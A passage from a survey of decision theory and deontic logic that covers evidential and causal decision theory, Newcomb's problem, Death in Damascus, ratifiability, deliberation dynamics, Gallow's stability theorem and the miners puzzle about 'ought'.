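The debate remains open. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Demski last edited in May 2026, still presents the approach as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* prefers a more conventional method, in which the agent uses everything it currently knows to choose its commitments for the future. Such an agent would pay in counterfactual mugging only if it had foreseen the game and committed itself to paying before the coin landed. A mistake in its original prior, even one about mathematics, wouldn't bind it forever. But an agent that could bind itself from the moment it was created might make its most lasting commitments when it knew least, so the essay considers it unsafe to let a new agent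 modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

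## Rankings that change as the agent predicts its own choice

An agent can also get evidence from noticing what it is about to do. Suppose the miners go to whichever shaft they expect the rescuer to block. Leaning towards blocking A is then evidence that they are in A, which gives her a reason to lean further. If her act probabilities (her probabilities for which action she will choose) bear on where the miners are, her ranking can change before she gets any outside news. In other problems, leaning towards an action is evidence against it, so the action falls in the agent's ranking as the agent becomes more confident of choosing it.

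### Causal and evidential expected utility

An action can be evidence about a state without affecting it. Decision theorists then disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state given the action, while causal decision theory uses the probability of the state alone:

Evidential value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A in S)

Causal value of A = Σ P(S) × u(A in S)

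Here the states S are facts that the agent's choice cannot influence.

The evidential and causal theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the version in Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, someone may take 1,000 dollars or refuse it. Yesterday a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time put a million dollars in her bank account if he expected her to refuse. Refusing has an evidential value of 800,000 dollars and taking the money has one of 201,000, so she should refuse according to the evidential theory. According to the causal theory, she should take the money, because her choice can't change whether the million is in her account and taking the money makes her 1,000 dollars richer either way.

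Neither piece of advice depends on her act probabilities. But she can foresee that the evidential ranking would reverse if she checked her balance before choosing, because she would then want to take the 1,000 dollars whatever she found. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a principle that rules this out: if someone is rational, she can't predict that she will later wish she had chosen differently. He argues that standard evidential theory violates this principle and that standard causal theory does not.

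### Death in Damascus

The causal theory also has trouble with predictors. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the classic example in 1978, in the paper that introduced the theory. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him that he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death follows an appointment book that he filled in weeks earlier from reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in the city named in the book.

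Suppose the man knows all this, and that Death's predictions are right 90 per cent of the time whichever city he chooses. Let x be his probability of going to Aleppo. His probability that the book says "Aleppo" is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the causal values are:

Aleppo: 0.9 − 0.8x

Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8x

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
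|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each city looks less safe the more he expects to choose it, and the two look equally safe only at x = 0.5. Once he decides on Aleppo or Damascus, the other city looks nine times as safe.

His beliefs are not at fault, because when x is 0.2, Aleppo's value of 0.74 is exactly the average of the values it will have once he knows his choice (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9). He also can't foresee a reversal like the one the urn produces, because Aleppo will still rank first if he learns that he will stay in Damascus. But he can foresee that whichever city he chooses will rank second by the time he has chosen it.

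Each city's causal value is the chance that he would survive if he went there. These values can differ greatly from his overall chance of surviving, which is 0.1 whatever x is, because Death finds him nine times in ten wherever he goes. The evidential theory therefore ranks the two cities equally, or ranks staying higher if the journey to Aleppo has any disadvantage.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose own theory was evidential, tried to deal with Newcomb's problem by asking how an action would look to someone who had decided on it. In 1983 he suggested that an agent should choose only a ratifiable action, one that is still best on the supposition that she will perform it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. If U(B | A) is the causal value B would have if the agent were certain of choosing A, then A is ratifiable when

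U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

In Newcomb's problem, someone certain to refuse the 1,000 dollars would value refusing at 800,000 dollars and taking at 801,000, so refusing is not ratifiable. Someone certain to take it would value taking at 201,000 and refusing at 200,000, so taking is ratifiable. An evidential decision theorist who accepts only ratifiable actions therefore takes the 1,000 dollars, as causal decision theory recommends.

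The ratifiability test does not always single out the best action. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who foresees which of two actions someone will choose and rewards her for it, with 1 for one action and 2 for the other. Both actions are ratifiable, so the test gives her no reason to prefer the larger reward. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable. Skyrms proves that an agent who is certain he will maximise expected utility, and who knows how he would break any tie, must also be certain that he will choose a ratifiable action. Since the man has no ratifiable action, he cannot know both of these things about himself.

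If the man can toss a coin without penalty and Death cannot predict how it will land, tossing it gives him an even chance of survival and is ratifiable. But Skyrms warns against assuming that this option exists, since Death might predict the toss or randomising might carry a large penalty. Skyrms thinks that when no action is ratifiable, an agent who recognises this may as well choose the action that currently has the highest expected utility and accept the regret.

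### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms also developed deliberation dynamics, a theory of how an agent's ranking and her act probabilities influence each other over time. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes a loop in which the agent calculates the expected utility of each option, raises her probability of choosing the best one, revises her beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again. She stops when another round would change nothing.

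For the man in Damascus, Aleppo's advantage over Damascus is 0.8 − 1.6x. Suppose he revises x in proportion to this advantage:

new x = x + k(0.8 − 1.6x)

The constant k measures how strongly he reacts. If he starts at x = 0.2 and k is 0.25, x goes to 0.32, 0.39, 0.44 and so on towards 0.5. Aleppo stays slightly ahead throughout, so his ranking never reverses. If k is 1, x goes to 0.68, 0.39, 0.56 and so on. The top-ranked city changes at every step, but the swings shrink and x still approaches 0.5. If k is 1.25, x alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

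How often he changes his mind therefore depends on how abruptly he revises his act probabilities, although the evidence about Death is the same in all three cases. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous adjustment is certain to reach the balance point in this problem without oscillating.

Once he reaches equilibrium, the cities tie and he still has to choose one. Arntzenius says that a rational person must always be at such an equilibrium, and treats acting from it as performing a "mixed" act, here half Aleppo and half Damascus. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many cases this proposal depends on miscalculating expected utilities. Plommer tentatively defends James Joyce's alternative, that the man should pick a city once he has used all the evidence his deliberation provides. Schwarz discusses the idea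 that decision theory should recommend a state of indecision here instead of an act.

The balance point can differ from a half. If the journey to Aleppo reduces the agent's payoff by a tenth of the value of survival, the cities tie at x = 0.4375. The point can be hard to find in problems with many options, but Armendt thinks that someone who recognises the pattern can skip the calculation and just pick.

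Enough self-knowledge might make evidential and causal decision theory agree. Ellery Eells argued that whatever the predictor detects can affect an agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so if she knows those fully, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Simon Huttegger modeled this as a process in which the correlation between choice and state fades as she deliberates, and showed that an evidential agent who reasons this way takes the 1,000 dollars in Newcomb's problem.

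Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, finds that the method fails to reconcile the theories in the version where fleeing reduces the man's payoff by a tenth of the value of survival. The man begins with two conditional probabilities that the book names Aleppo, one given that he goes there and one given that he stays. Khan lets them move towards each other at the same rate until they meet. The man becomes certain to stay if they initially add up to more than 0.9, and certain to flee if they add up to less. With a 90 per cent reliable Death they add up to 1, so the evidential agent stays in Damascus while the causal one remains undecided between the cities. Eells's idea is also doubtful when the agent believes that the predictor knows her better than she knows herself, because her choice can then still be evidence about the prediction.

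### Murder Lesion

Most people have no firm view about which city the man should choose. In 2007 Andy Egan gave cases where he thought the right answer was clear and the causal theory gave the wrong one. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him would be worth 10 to her, missing him −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and doubts that she will go through with it. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

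Egan gives no exact probabilities, so suppose that 80 per cent of people who would shoot have the lesion and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't, and that those with the lesion always miss and the others always hit. If s is Mary's probability of shooting, her probability that a shot would hit is 0.8 − 0.6s, and the causal value of shooting is

10(0.8 − 0.6s) − 10(0.2 + 0.6s) = 6 − 12s.

At s = 0.1, shooting is worth 4.8 and the causal theory recommends it. If Mary then becomes certain that she will shoot, the value of shooting falls to −6. Egan concludes that the theory recommends an action that Mary can confidently expect to turn out worse than the alternative.

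Joyce replied in 2012 that Mary shouldn't act on the figure of 4.8, because her inclination to shoot is available evidence that she hasn't yet used. Once she has used it, s is 0.5, shooting and refraining are both worth 0, and the causal theory lets her pick either. This answers the complaint that the theory ignores the lesion, but it doesn't accommodate the intuition that she must not shoot. Joyce suspects that the intuition comes partly from how the case is framed and from loss aversion.

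Armendt replies that the causal theory evaluates Mary's options by her current beliefs, whether or not she has reached equilibrium. By that standard, shooting was better given her initial beliefs, and refraining is better once she expects to shoot and miss. He thinks Egan takes advice that was correct for her earlier beliefs and applies it after they have changed. Armendt also thinks the intuition against shooting comes from stopping the deliberation too soon. If Mary deliberates one step further and expects to refrain, she probably lacks the lesion, and shooting looks better again.

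This is a good defence of the theory's consistency. But people like Mary who shoot will lose 6 on average, while those who refrain lose nothing. Causal theorists answer that most of those who shoot already had the lesion, just as most people who take the 1,000 dollars had already missed the million. *Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed, 2010) therefore argues that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever objection Newcomb's problem already raises against the causal theory. Someone who isn't troubled that agents who take the 1,000 dollars do worse has little reason to be troubled that people like Mary do worse when they shoot.

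### When there is a safer option

The difficulty is harder to dismiss when the agent can make its choice unpredictable. Suppose a merchant in Damascus will sell the man an unpredictable coin for a small price. People who choose a city themselves survive one time in ten, compared with one time in two for those who toss the coin. Yet under the causal theory, buying the coin is never his best option. His probabilities for the two cities being safe add up to 1, so at least one city always has a value of 0.5 or more, while the coin is worth 0.5 minus its price.

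Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised a similar case with a guaranteed prize. Someone may take an envelope containing 40 dollars or one of two boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has already filled the boxes. If he expected her to take one box, he put 100 dollars in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put 50 in each. The boxes together always contain 100 dollars, so at least one has an expected value of 50 or more, and under the causal theory she should not take the envelope. But most people who take a box find nothing in it.

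Solomon argues that the envelope is attractive because of ordinary aversion to risk. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, which lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than her worst outcome. Suppose the agent squares these chances, and believes there is a 0.5 probability that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 0.25 probability for each box. Each box is then worth 31.25 to her, so she prefers the envelope.

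She still can't settle on the envelope completely, because if she were certain that the predictor expected her to take it, she would also be certain that each box contained 50 dollars. If the predictor is perfect and she is equally likely to take either box, all three options tie when she is about 77 per cent likely to take the envelope. Solomon accepts that risk aversion can make the envelope permissible but not always required, and stays neutral on whether such aversion is rational. Risk aversion doesn't help with the merchant's coin, because using the coin is as much of a gamble as choosing a city. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which responds to a counterexample that Arif Ahmed published in 2014, argues that the causal theory's account of what depends on a choice is too narrow.

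### Permissions that expire when used

Gallow thinks unstable advice is a defect even when each piece of it fits the agent's beliefs. If going to Aleppo is a rational choice, then a man who chooses it should be choosing rationally. But under the causal theory, he is permitted to go only while he thinks he will probably stay, and he loses that permission as he sets off. Gallow does not consider this a genuine permission, because it expires whenever someone uses it.

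Armendt argues that the theory doesn't withdraw its earlier advice, but gives new advice because the man has new information. An adviser who changes her recommendation as reports come in is different from one who wavers for no reason. The comparison is only partly apt, because the man's new information comes from following the advice, and he knew from the start that it would. Still, he can't choose a city just by avoiding advice that will change, since advice to stay in Damascus would change in the same way.

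The causal theory's advice looks stranger in a case that Gallow calls Three Doors. Door P pays 100 dollars and door X loses 100. Door Q pays 101 dollars if an infallible predictor expected the agent to choose X, and nothing otherwise. If she is more than about 99 per cent sure that she will choose X, Q is the best choice under the causal theory. Yet nobody should choose X, and anyone who chooses Q will get nothing, because the predictor will have foreseen it. Armendt could answer that Q is best only if she has a very odd belief about what she will do. If she keeps deliberating, she becomes less sure that she will choose X, and P becomes the best choice.

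Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it can rank all the options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. Changes in act probabilities affect neither, so they can't change the ranking. Evidential theory is stable, and so is a theory that counts an action as rational if some equilibrium gives it a positive probability. The latter permits the man to go to either city, whichever way he is leaning.

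Stability also has an awkward consequence. When the man is 95 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo, he is 86 per cent sure that Death will be there. The equilibrium theory still permits him to go, even though he thinks he would probably live if he stayed in Damascus.

### Gallow's theorem

Gallow proves that a stable theory must also violate a causal form of the sure-thing principle. The principle applies when the agent's choice does not affect whether E is true, and actions A and B are equally rational supposing E is false. In that case, according to the principle, A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B supposing E is true.

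His proof makes two further assumptions. The first is that choosing an option is irrational if some value is higher than all its possible outcomes and lower than all the possible outcomes of every alternative. The second is that, for a risk-neutral agent, a stable theory treats expected values like known ones, so if the options have the same expected values given each choice in two problems, the theory ranks them the same way in both.

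The proof also works if Death is never wrong. In this version, the earthquake problem, there is a 0.2 probability that an earthquake will strike Damascus tomorrow, whatever the man does. The earthquake would kill him if he stayed in Damascus, and would keep Death away from Aleppo. If it strikes, going to Aleppo is the only rational choice, by the assumption about hopeless options. If it doesn't, the two cities are symmetrical, because each is fatal if he chooses it and safe if he doesn't. A stable theory's ranking can't depend on his act probabilities, so it must rank the cities equally in this case. By the sure-thing principle, it must rank Aleppo first overall.

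In the coin problem there is no earthquake, but Death has sometimes arranged for a coin toss to decide whether the man lives, wherever he is. The man thinks the probability of a toss is 0.4 if he goes to Aleppo and zero if he stays. Both cities are worth 0.5 if there is a toss and are symmetrical again if there isn't, so the sure-thing principle requires a stable theory to rank them equally overall.

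Yet the expected values are the same in both problems:

| | If he goes to Aleppo | If he stays in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of Aleppo | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expected value of Damascus | 0.8 | 0 |

In the earthquake problem, if he goes to Aleppo, that city saves him only if the earthquake strikes, so his chance of being saved is 0.2. In the coin problem, it saves him only through the coin toss, so his chance is 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. Under the risk-neutrality assumption, a stable theory must rank the cities the same way in both problems. But the sure-thing principle requires it to rank Aleppo first in one problem and the cities equally in the other, which is a contradiction.

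The assumption about hopeless options is hard to fault. If an earthquake is certain, the agent will die in Damascus and survive in Aleppo, and evidential theorists agree that it should choose Aleppo.

The assumption of risk neutrality equates 50 dollars with an even chance of 100, and it ignores where the expected values come from. It therefore treats an earthquake unconnected with the man's choice the same way as a coin toss that he expects only if he goes to Aleppo. Orthodox causal theory also ignores this difference, because it values each city by averaging its row of the table according to his act probabilities. A philosopher who wants to amend the causal theory would need a reason to start treating the two cases differently.

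It may be better to object to the requirement that a stable theory rank every pair of options. Someone might say that the cities are incomparable, rather than equally good, when there is no earthquake, and then the sure-thing principle does not apply. Gallow suggests that such a person read "at least as rational as" to mean "not less rational than", but this makes the principle more demanding. People who can't compare two options often still can't after one improves slightly, so they may doubt that a small chance of an earthquake must make one city more rational to choose than the other.

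Gallow also proves a similar result for a weaker principle, which applies only when both actions have the same outcome if E is false. He assumes in this proof that removing a hopeless option never makes a rational choice irrational. Orthodox causal theory violates that assumption in Three Doors, where removing X makes Q irrational.

The earthquake problem shows what can happen when a theory gives up the sure-thing principle. The equilibrium theory still permits either city, even though Damascus now has a one-in-five chance of being destroyed, because the earthquake only moves the balance point from x = 0.5 to x = 0.625. Evidential theory ranks Aleppo first, but it also does so in the coin problem, where the principle requires a tie. Orthodox causal theory obeys the principle. If the man is evenly undecided, it ranks Aleppo above Damascus by 0.6 to 0.4, and it reverses that ranking once he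 is more than 62.5 per cent sure that he will go there.

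## What an agent ought to do when it does not know the facts

So far, this report has mostly treated an agent's ranking of actions as a comparison of expected values. Outside decision theory, people usually express the result with the word "ought", as when the rescuer at the mine concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open. Reasoning with this word in the miners case leads to a contradiction, even though nobody disputes the numbers. The proposed solutions differ on whether an agent whose ranking reverses should say that her earlier judgement was false or that it was true given what she knew.

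### The miners argument

Kolodny and MacFarlane set out the contradiction in five sentences:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, we ought to block B.
4. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
5. So either we ought to block shaft A or we ought to block shaft B.

The first four sentences all seem true. Saving nine miners for certain is better than an even chance of saving ten, and the two conditionals are what a rescuer would naturally think while deciding what to do. But the last seems to follow from the three before it, and it contradicts the first.

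The argument resembles the sure-thing principle, but that principle applies only when the same action is better in both cases. "Block a shaft" covers two different actions. Blocking A is better than blocking neither if the miners are in A, and blocking B is better if they are in B. Someone who tosses a coin to choose which shaft to block saves five miners on average wherever they are, compared with nine if she blocks neither. The ranking of actions is coherent, so the trouble must come from a premise, the meaning of "ought" or the logic.

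### Whose information counts

Objectivists hold that an agent ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. They reject the first sentence, because blocking the right shaft would save everyone. The obvious objection is that this "ought" is useless to someone who has to decide without knowing all the facts. G. E. Moore replied that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably best. His reply doesn't help the rescuer, who is certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best action in light of all the facts.

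Objectivism also has trouble with advisers who know more than the agent but not everything. The adviser in the earlier example knows that a clay wall will collapse if both shafts stay open, but doesn't know where the miners are. He tells the rescuer that she ought to block A, since that now guarantees that nine survive. His advice is good, but objectivists must call it false, because some other action would save all ten.

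Subjectivists hold that an agent ought to do what is best in light of what she knows. They accept the first sentence and reject at least one of the conditionals, keeping only weaker versions such as "If we know that the miners are in A, we ought to block A." But suppose an adviser who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuer, "No, you ought to block A." If subjectivism is right, he is making a false claim about what her evidence supports, yet he isn't talking about her evidence. As Judith Thomson pointed out, an adviser should find out what is the case, not just what the other person believes.

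A subjectivist might answer that the advice becomes true when the rescuer hears it, because it gives her new evidence. This reply works only if she trusts the adviser. If she thinks he is malicious, she learns nothing from him about where the miners are, so on the subjectivist view his advice stays false, even though he knows that blocking A would save everyone.

Replacing the plain conditionals with ones about knowledge changes their meaning too. Carr's *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who thinks that, if her partner has planned a surprise party for her, she should avoid finding out about it. This thought stops making sense if she adds "and I know it" to the condition. The rescuer can also accept that she ought to block A if the miners are in A, while being certain that she won't find out where they are in time.

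Perhaps "ought" has two senses, and the first sentence uses the subjective sense while the conditionals use the objective one. The conclusion would then be about what we objectively ought to do, which is compatible with the first sentence. Many moral philosophers already draw this distinction. But if the rescuer uses one sense and the adviser the other, his "No" doesn't contradict what she said. The adviser who knows about the clay wall also seems to need a third sense, because blocking A isn't best given either the rescuer's evidence or all the facts. More advisers with different partial knowledge would require still more senses.

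Contextualists avoid this multiplication by giving "ought" one meaning and letting context supply the information it depends on. If that information is always the speaker's, the rescuer and adviser still talk past each other, like someone in Miami who says "It's warm here" and someone in Anchorage who answers "No, it isn't." A more flexible contextualist can say that both claims depend on the information the two have between them. But an unexpected adviser might turn up. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine physicists running a neutrino experiment in a neighbouring shaft who hear sounds from A. If the rescuer's claim already depended on anything such people might know, she had no good reason to make it, and contextualism would have the same problem as objectivism.

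Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer a relativist account, in which the truth of an "ought" claim depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. The rescuer's claim is true relative to her information but false relative to the adviser's, so the adviser is right to reject it. If she later learns that the miners are in A, she must also say that her earlier claim was false, even though her reasoning was faultless when she made it. A contextualist can still say that the earlier claim was true, given the evidence she had then.

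How much the adviser cases prove depends on what the adviser's "No" rejects. He might be objecting to the rescuer's plan instead of contradicting what she said. *What we know and what to do* (Charlow 2011) warns against relying heavily on intuitions about disagreement. It gives a simpler reason to accept the conditionals: we judge them by adding "the miners are in A" to what we know and asking what we should then do.

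### Rejecting modus ponens

Kolodny and MacFarlane accept all four premises but reject the inference. The inference uses modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. It also uses proof by cases, since the same conclusion follows from supposing that the miners are in A and from supposing that they are in B.

They blame modus ponens because a similar argument fails without using proof by cases. Its first premise is that we ought to block neither shaft, so it is not true that we ought to block A. Its second is that if the miners are in A, we ought to block A. It concludes that the miners are not in A. This follows if modus ponens is valid and we may reject any supposition that leads to a contradiction, but nobody can locate the miners just by thinking about what to do.

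A less drastic response is to move "ought" to the front of the conditional, so that the second sentence means "It ought to be that, if the miners are in A, we block A." This stops us from inferring that we ought to block A. But on the usual view, something ought to be the case exactly when it is true in all the best possibilities compatible with what we know. We know the miners are in A or B, so in all the best possibilities we block whichever shaft they are in. We therefore still reach the equally bad conclusion that we ought to block a shaft.

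Vann McGee had already challenged modus ponens in 1985 with an example that doesn't involve "ought". The candidates in the 1980 US presidential election included two Republicans, Ronald Reagan and John Anderson, and a Democrat, Jimmy Carter. Before the election, it was true that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. It was also true that a Republican would win. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. Yet that seems false, because Carter was far ahead of Anderson.

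Kolodny and MacFarlane give up modus ponens as a general rule, but they show that most everyday uses survive. The rule is safe when we know that P is true. If the rescuers know that the miners are in A, they can infer that they ought to block A. The rule is also generally safe when the truth of Q doesn't depend on anyone's information. Suppose the miners have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B. We can then infer that they have one or the other. The rule fails when we only suppose that P is true and the truth of Q depends on what we know.

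### Serious information dependence

Their formal account represents information as a set i of possible worlds, those that might be actual given what is known. A function d picks out the most ideal worlds in the set. "We ought to do X" is true relative to i if we do X in every world in d(i). To evaluate "If P, we ought to do X", we remove the worlds where P is false and check whether we do X in all the ideal worlds of the smaller set. (Conditionals whose "if" clause itself contains "ought" or "might" need a more complicated rule.)

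Kolodny and MacFarlane call d seriously information-dependent if there are information states i₁ and i₂, with i₂ contained in i₁, and a world w in i₂ such that

w ∈ d(i₁) but w ∉ d(i₂).

In other words, a world that is ideal on less information is no longer ideal on more, although the new information has not ruled it out. In the miners case, each world combines a location with an action:

| World | Ideal before any news? | Ideal given that the miners are in A? |
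|---|---|---|
| Miners in A, block A | No | Yes |
| Miners in A, block B | No | No |
| Miners in A, block neither | Yes | No |
| Miners in B, block A | No | Ruled out |
| Miners in B, block B | No | Ruled out |
| Miners in B, block neither | Yes | Ruled out |

The third row matters most because it shows that, after the news, the world where the miners are in A and we block neither shaft is still possible but no longer ideal. Both conditionals come out true, as does "We ought to block neither", and there is no shaft that we ought to block.

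Without this feature, rejecting modus ponens would not be enough to avoid the paradox. Charlow considers a rule he calls Stability, which says that an ideal world stays ideal as long as new information doesn't rule it out. Take any world that is ideal now and in which the miners are in A. By Stability, it is still ideal once we suppose that they are in A. We block A in every world that is ideal on that supposition, so we block A in this one. The same reasoning applies to B, so we block a shaft in every world that is ideal now, and the paradox returns without modus ponens.

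Stability is hard to give up. For example, if the best restaurant in Manhattan is in SoHo, it must also be the best restaurant in SoHo. Angelika Kratzer's standard account of words like "ought" includes this rule, because it ranks worlds by a fixed set of priorities, and information only determines which worlds remain possible. *Miners and modals* (Boylan, 2018) applies this account to the mine and finds that if the ranking puts saving ten first, the conditionals are true but "We ought to block neither" is false. If the ranking puts blocking neither first, the conditionals are false.

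### Willer's way of keeping modus ponens

Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, accepts serious information dependence but argues that it gives no reason to reject modus ponens. The rule fails on Kolodny and MacFarlane's account because they evaluate premises and conclusion against the same information. On Willer's dynamic account, each premise adds to the information against which we evaluate the next sentence. Once we add "The miners are in A", it is true that we ought to block A, as modus ponens requires.

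A drawback is that an extra premise can make a conclusion stop following. "We are not obliged to block A" is true before we suppose anything about where the miners are, but false once we suppose they are in A. The argument that seemed to locate the miners fails because it still relies on that statement after making the supposition. Proof by cases also fails, because "We ought to block A or we ought to block B" is true under either supposition about where the miners are but false given the information the rescuers actually have.

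Willer's main argument for his approach is consistency. Kolodny and MacFarlane evaluate a conditional by adding its "if" clause to our information, so it is odd for them to evaluate an argument without adding its premises. This is a fair point about what "follows from" should mean, but a defender of the older definition can reply that we also want to know whether premises guarantee a conclusion when the evidence is held fixed. Both definitions give the rescuer the same guidance. She may suppose that the miners are in A and work out what she ought to do in that case, but she must not act on the result unless she learns that they are there.

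### What changes when information arrives

Charlow agrees that modus ponens fails for these conditionals but thinks this doesn't explain the puzzle. He also doubts that learning where the miners are changes which worlds are ideal. Saving all ten is the best outcome even for a rescuer who doesn't know how to achieve it.

He therefore distinguishes between basic ends, such as saving all ten miners, and practical ends, which can give the agent reasons for particular actions. A basic end becomes practical only if it is actionable, meaning that the agent's information guarantees that some available action will achieve it. No available action is guaranteed to save all ten, so that end is not yet practical. Saving at least nine is actionable, because leaving both shafts open will achieve it. Once we suppose that the miners are in A, saving all ten becomes actionable too, and the agent ought to block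 A.

This keeps the ranking of outcomes fixed while the ranking of actions changes, as in an expected-utility calculation. Charlow's basic version implies only that it is not the case that we should block a shaft. To get the stronger claim that we should block neither, he has to count the unattainable end of saving ten against an action. Boylan also thinks Charlow may be reading too much into the theory when he worries about ideal worlds, since an order used to interpret "ought" need not measure how good the worlds are.

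The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani and the linguists Magdalena Kaufmann and Stefan Kaufmann proposed a similar solution that divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each action the agent can knowingly choose. It ranks each action by the goals achieved in every world in its group. In Carr's example, there are three envelopes. Either A or B contains 10 dollars and the other is empty, while C contains 9 dollars. Neither A nor B guarantees any money, so the agent should take C. If she supposes that the 10 dollars are in A, taking A guarantees 10 dollars and ranks highest.

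The weakness appears when the agent has good but inconclusive evidence. Carr changes the example so that the agent is 97 per cent confident that the 10 dollars are in A. Taking A is now worth 9.70 dollars on average, but C still ranks first because only C guarantees 9. At the mine, two spells of tapping raised the rescuer's probability for A to 0.985, which made blocking A the best action. Under the partition account she should still block neither shaft, and under Charlow's she should block A only if 0.985 counts as knowing where the miners are. Both accounts give the right answer at even odds and after certain news, but they miss the change in the best action when the probability passes 0.9.

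Carr concludes that these theories, like Kratzer's, mistakenly build a decision rule into the meaning of "ought". She thinks we should be able to use the word to report both what maximises expected value and what follows from other rules. She therefore adds a separate element for the norms of choice under uncertainty and lets the context determine it. This generalises the standard account rather than minimally repairing it. Kolodny and MacFarlane also leave room for such norms, since they let consequentialists define the ideal worlds by expected utility. Boylan objects that their theory doesn't explain where the dependence on information comes from.

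Kratzer suggests keeping the standard account and saying that the priorities change between sentences. "We ought to block neither" would then be about sensible action in ignorance, and the conditionals would be about the best result. Carr objects that nothing in the conversation signals such a change. Boylan finds the idea plausible for the miners but gives a parallel case in which nobody has to choose an action. Billy tosses a fair coin to decide whether to study for an exam. If he doesn't study, Alex always beats him. If he does, Billy comes top 66 per cent of the time. Alex therefore comes top about two times in three, so we can say that Alex should come top, but if Billy studied, Billy should come top.

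"Should" here is about what is likely, so neither the distinction between what is best and what is sensible nor a list of available actions explains the change. Boylan concludes that the common factor is probability. This fits the view that the rescuer's ranking depends on both which locations are possible and how likely each one is.

### "Should" and "must"

Silk (2015), in *Deontic Conditionals*, defends the standard general treatment of conditionals and words like "ought", and argues that the puzzle comes from a special feature of weaker words such as "ought" and "should". Suppose a rescue team has never lost anyone and intends to keep it that way. Its leader says the team must block A if the miners are in A, and must block B if they are in B. It would be strange for her to add that the team may block neither. If she used "should" instead of "must" in the conditionals, there would be no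 such conflict.

Silk thinks the "must" conditionals express an obligation that depends on where the miners are, whether or not anyone knows. The "should" conditionals only describe what is best under a supposition. This is a problem for Kolodny and MacFarlane because their method would make the "must" conditionals compatible with "We may block neither". They can't say that "must" doesn't depend on information, since a leader who has given up on locating the miners can sensibly say, "We must block neither shaft."

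Charlow noticed the same contrast and explains it by letting "must" depend on basic ends and "should" on practical ones. But on his account, "We must block one of the shafts" is true even while the miners' location is unknown. He accepts this if the sentence means "To save everyone, we must block one of them", and says it sounds wrong because "must" usually works as a command. Carr doesn't share his judgement that the "must" version is inconsistent, and Silk acknowledges that reactions to some examples are vague and vary with small changes in context. The contrast is some evidence that English has more than one way to relate obligation to information, but it is too uncertain a basis for choosing between theories.

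### The new miners puzzle

A second puzzle arises even if we distinguish an objective "ought" from a subjective one. The original case shows that an agent may subjectively have to do something she knows is objectively wrong, since the rescuer knows that leaving both shafts open isn't the best action. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, argue that even when an agent knows she objectively ought to do something, it may not be true that she subjectively ought to do it.

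The rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B, but not which. Blocking either one entails blocking a shaft. Muñoz and Spencer add upward monotonicity, the principle that if an agent ought to do X, and doing X entails doing Y, then she ought to do Y. For example, if she ought to go to Paris, she ought to go to France. It follows that the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft wherever the miners are, and she can know this for certain, even though she subjectively ought to block neither.

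Upward monotonicity follows from the standard view that an agent ought to do what she does in all the best worlds, because if she blocks shaft A in all of them, she blocks a shaft in all of them. Muñoz and Spencer also support it with an example of negation. "You don't have to wear a tie or scarf" clearly implies "You don't have to wear a tie." This implication would fail if someone could be required to wear a tie without being required to wear a tie or scarf.

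This principle faces two well-known objections. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that it implies that someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. Defenders reply that this conclusion may be true and sound wrong only because it suggests that burning the letter would be acceptable. The second objection is the case of Professor Procrastinate. Actualists say he ought to accept the review and write it, but ought not to accept it. Muñoz and Spencer answer that accepting leads to the worst result only because of what he will do next. A rescuer who knew all the facts would block the right shaft, so blocking a shaft would not lead her to disaster.

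An actualist may not be satisfied with this answer. The facts include which shaft the rescuer would pick if she decided to block one without knowing where the miners are. If she would pick the wrong one, blocking a shaft would drown all ten miners, and it is hard to see why she objectively ought to do it. Muñoz and Spencer avoid this result by taking the objective "ought" to concern what she should do if she knew the facts. Their argument works on that common understanding, but then it may be unsurprising that the rescuer shouldn't act on the conclusion, because it describes what she should do with knowledge she doesn't have.

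The same difficulty affects advice. An adviser who knows only that the miners are in one of the shafts knows that the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft, but "Block a shaft!" would be terrible advice. Even an adviser who knows the miners are in A shouldn't answer yes to "Should I block a shaft?" unless he can also say which one.

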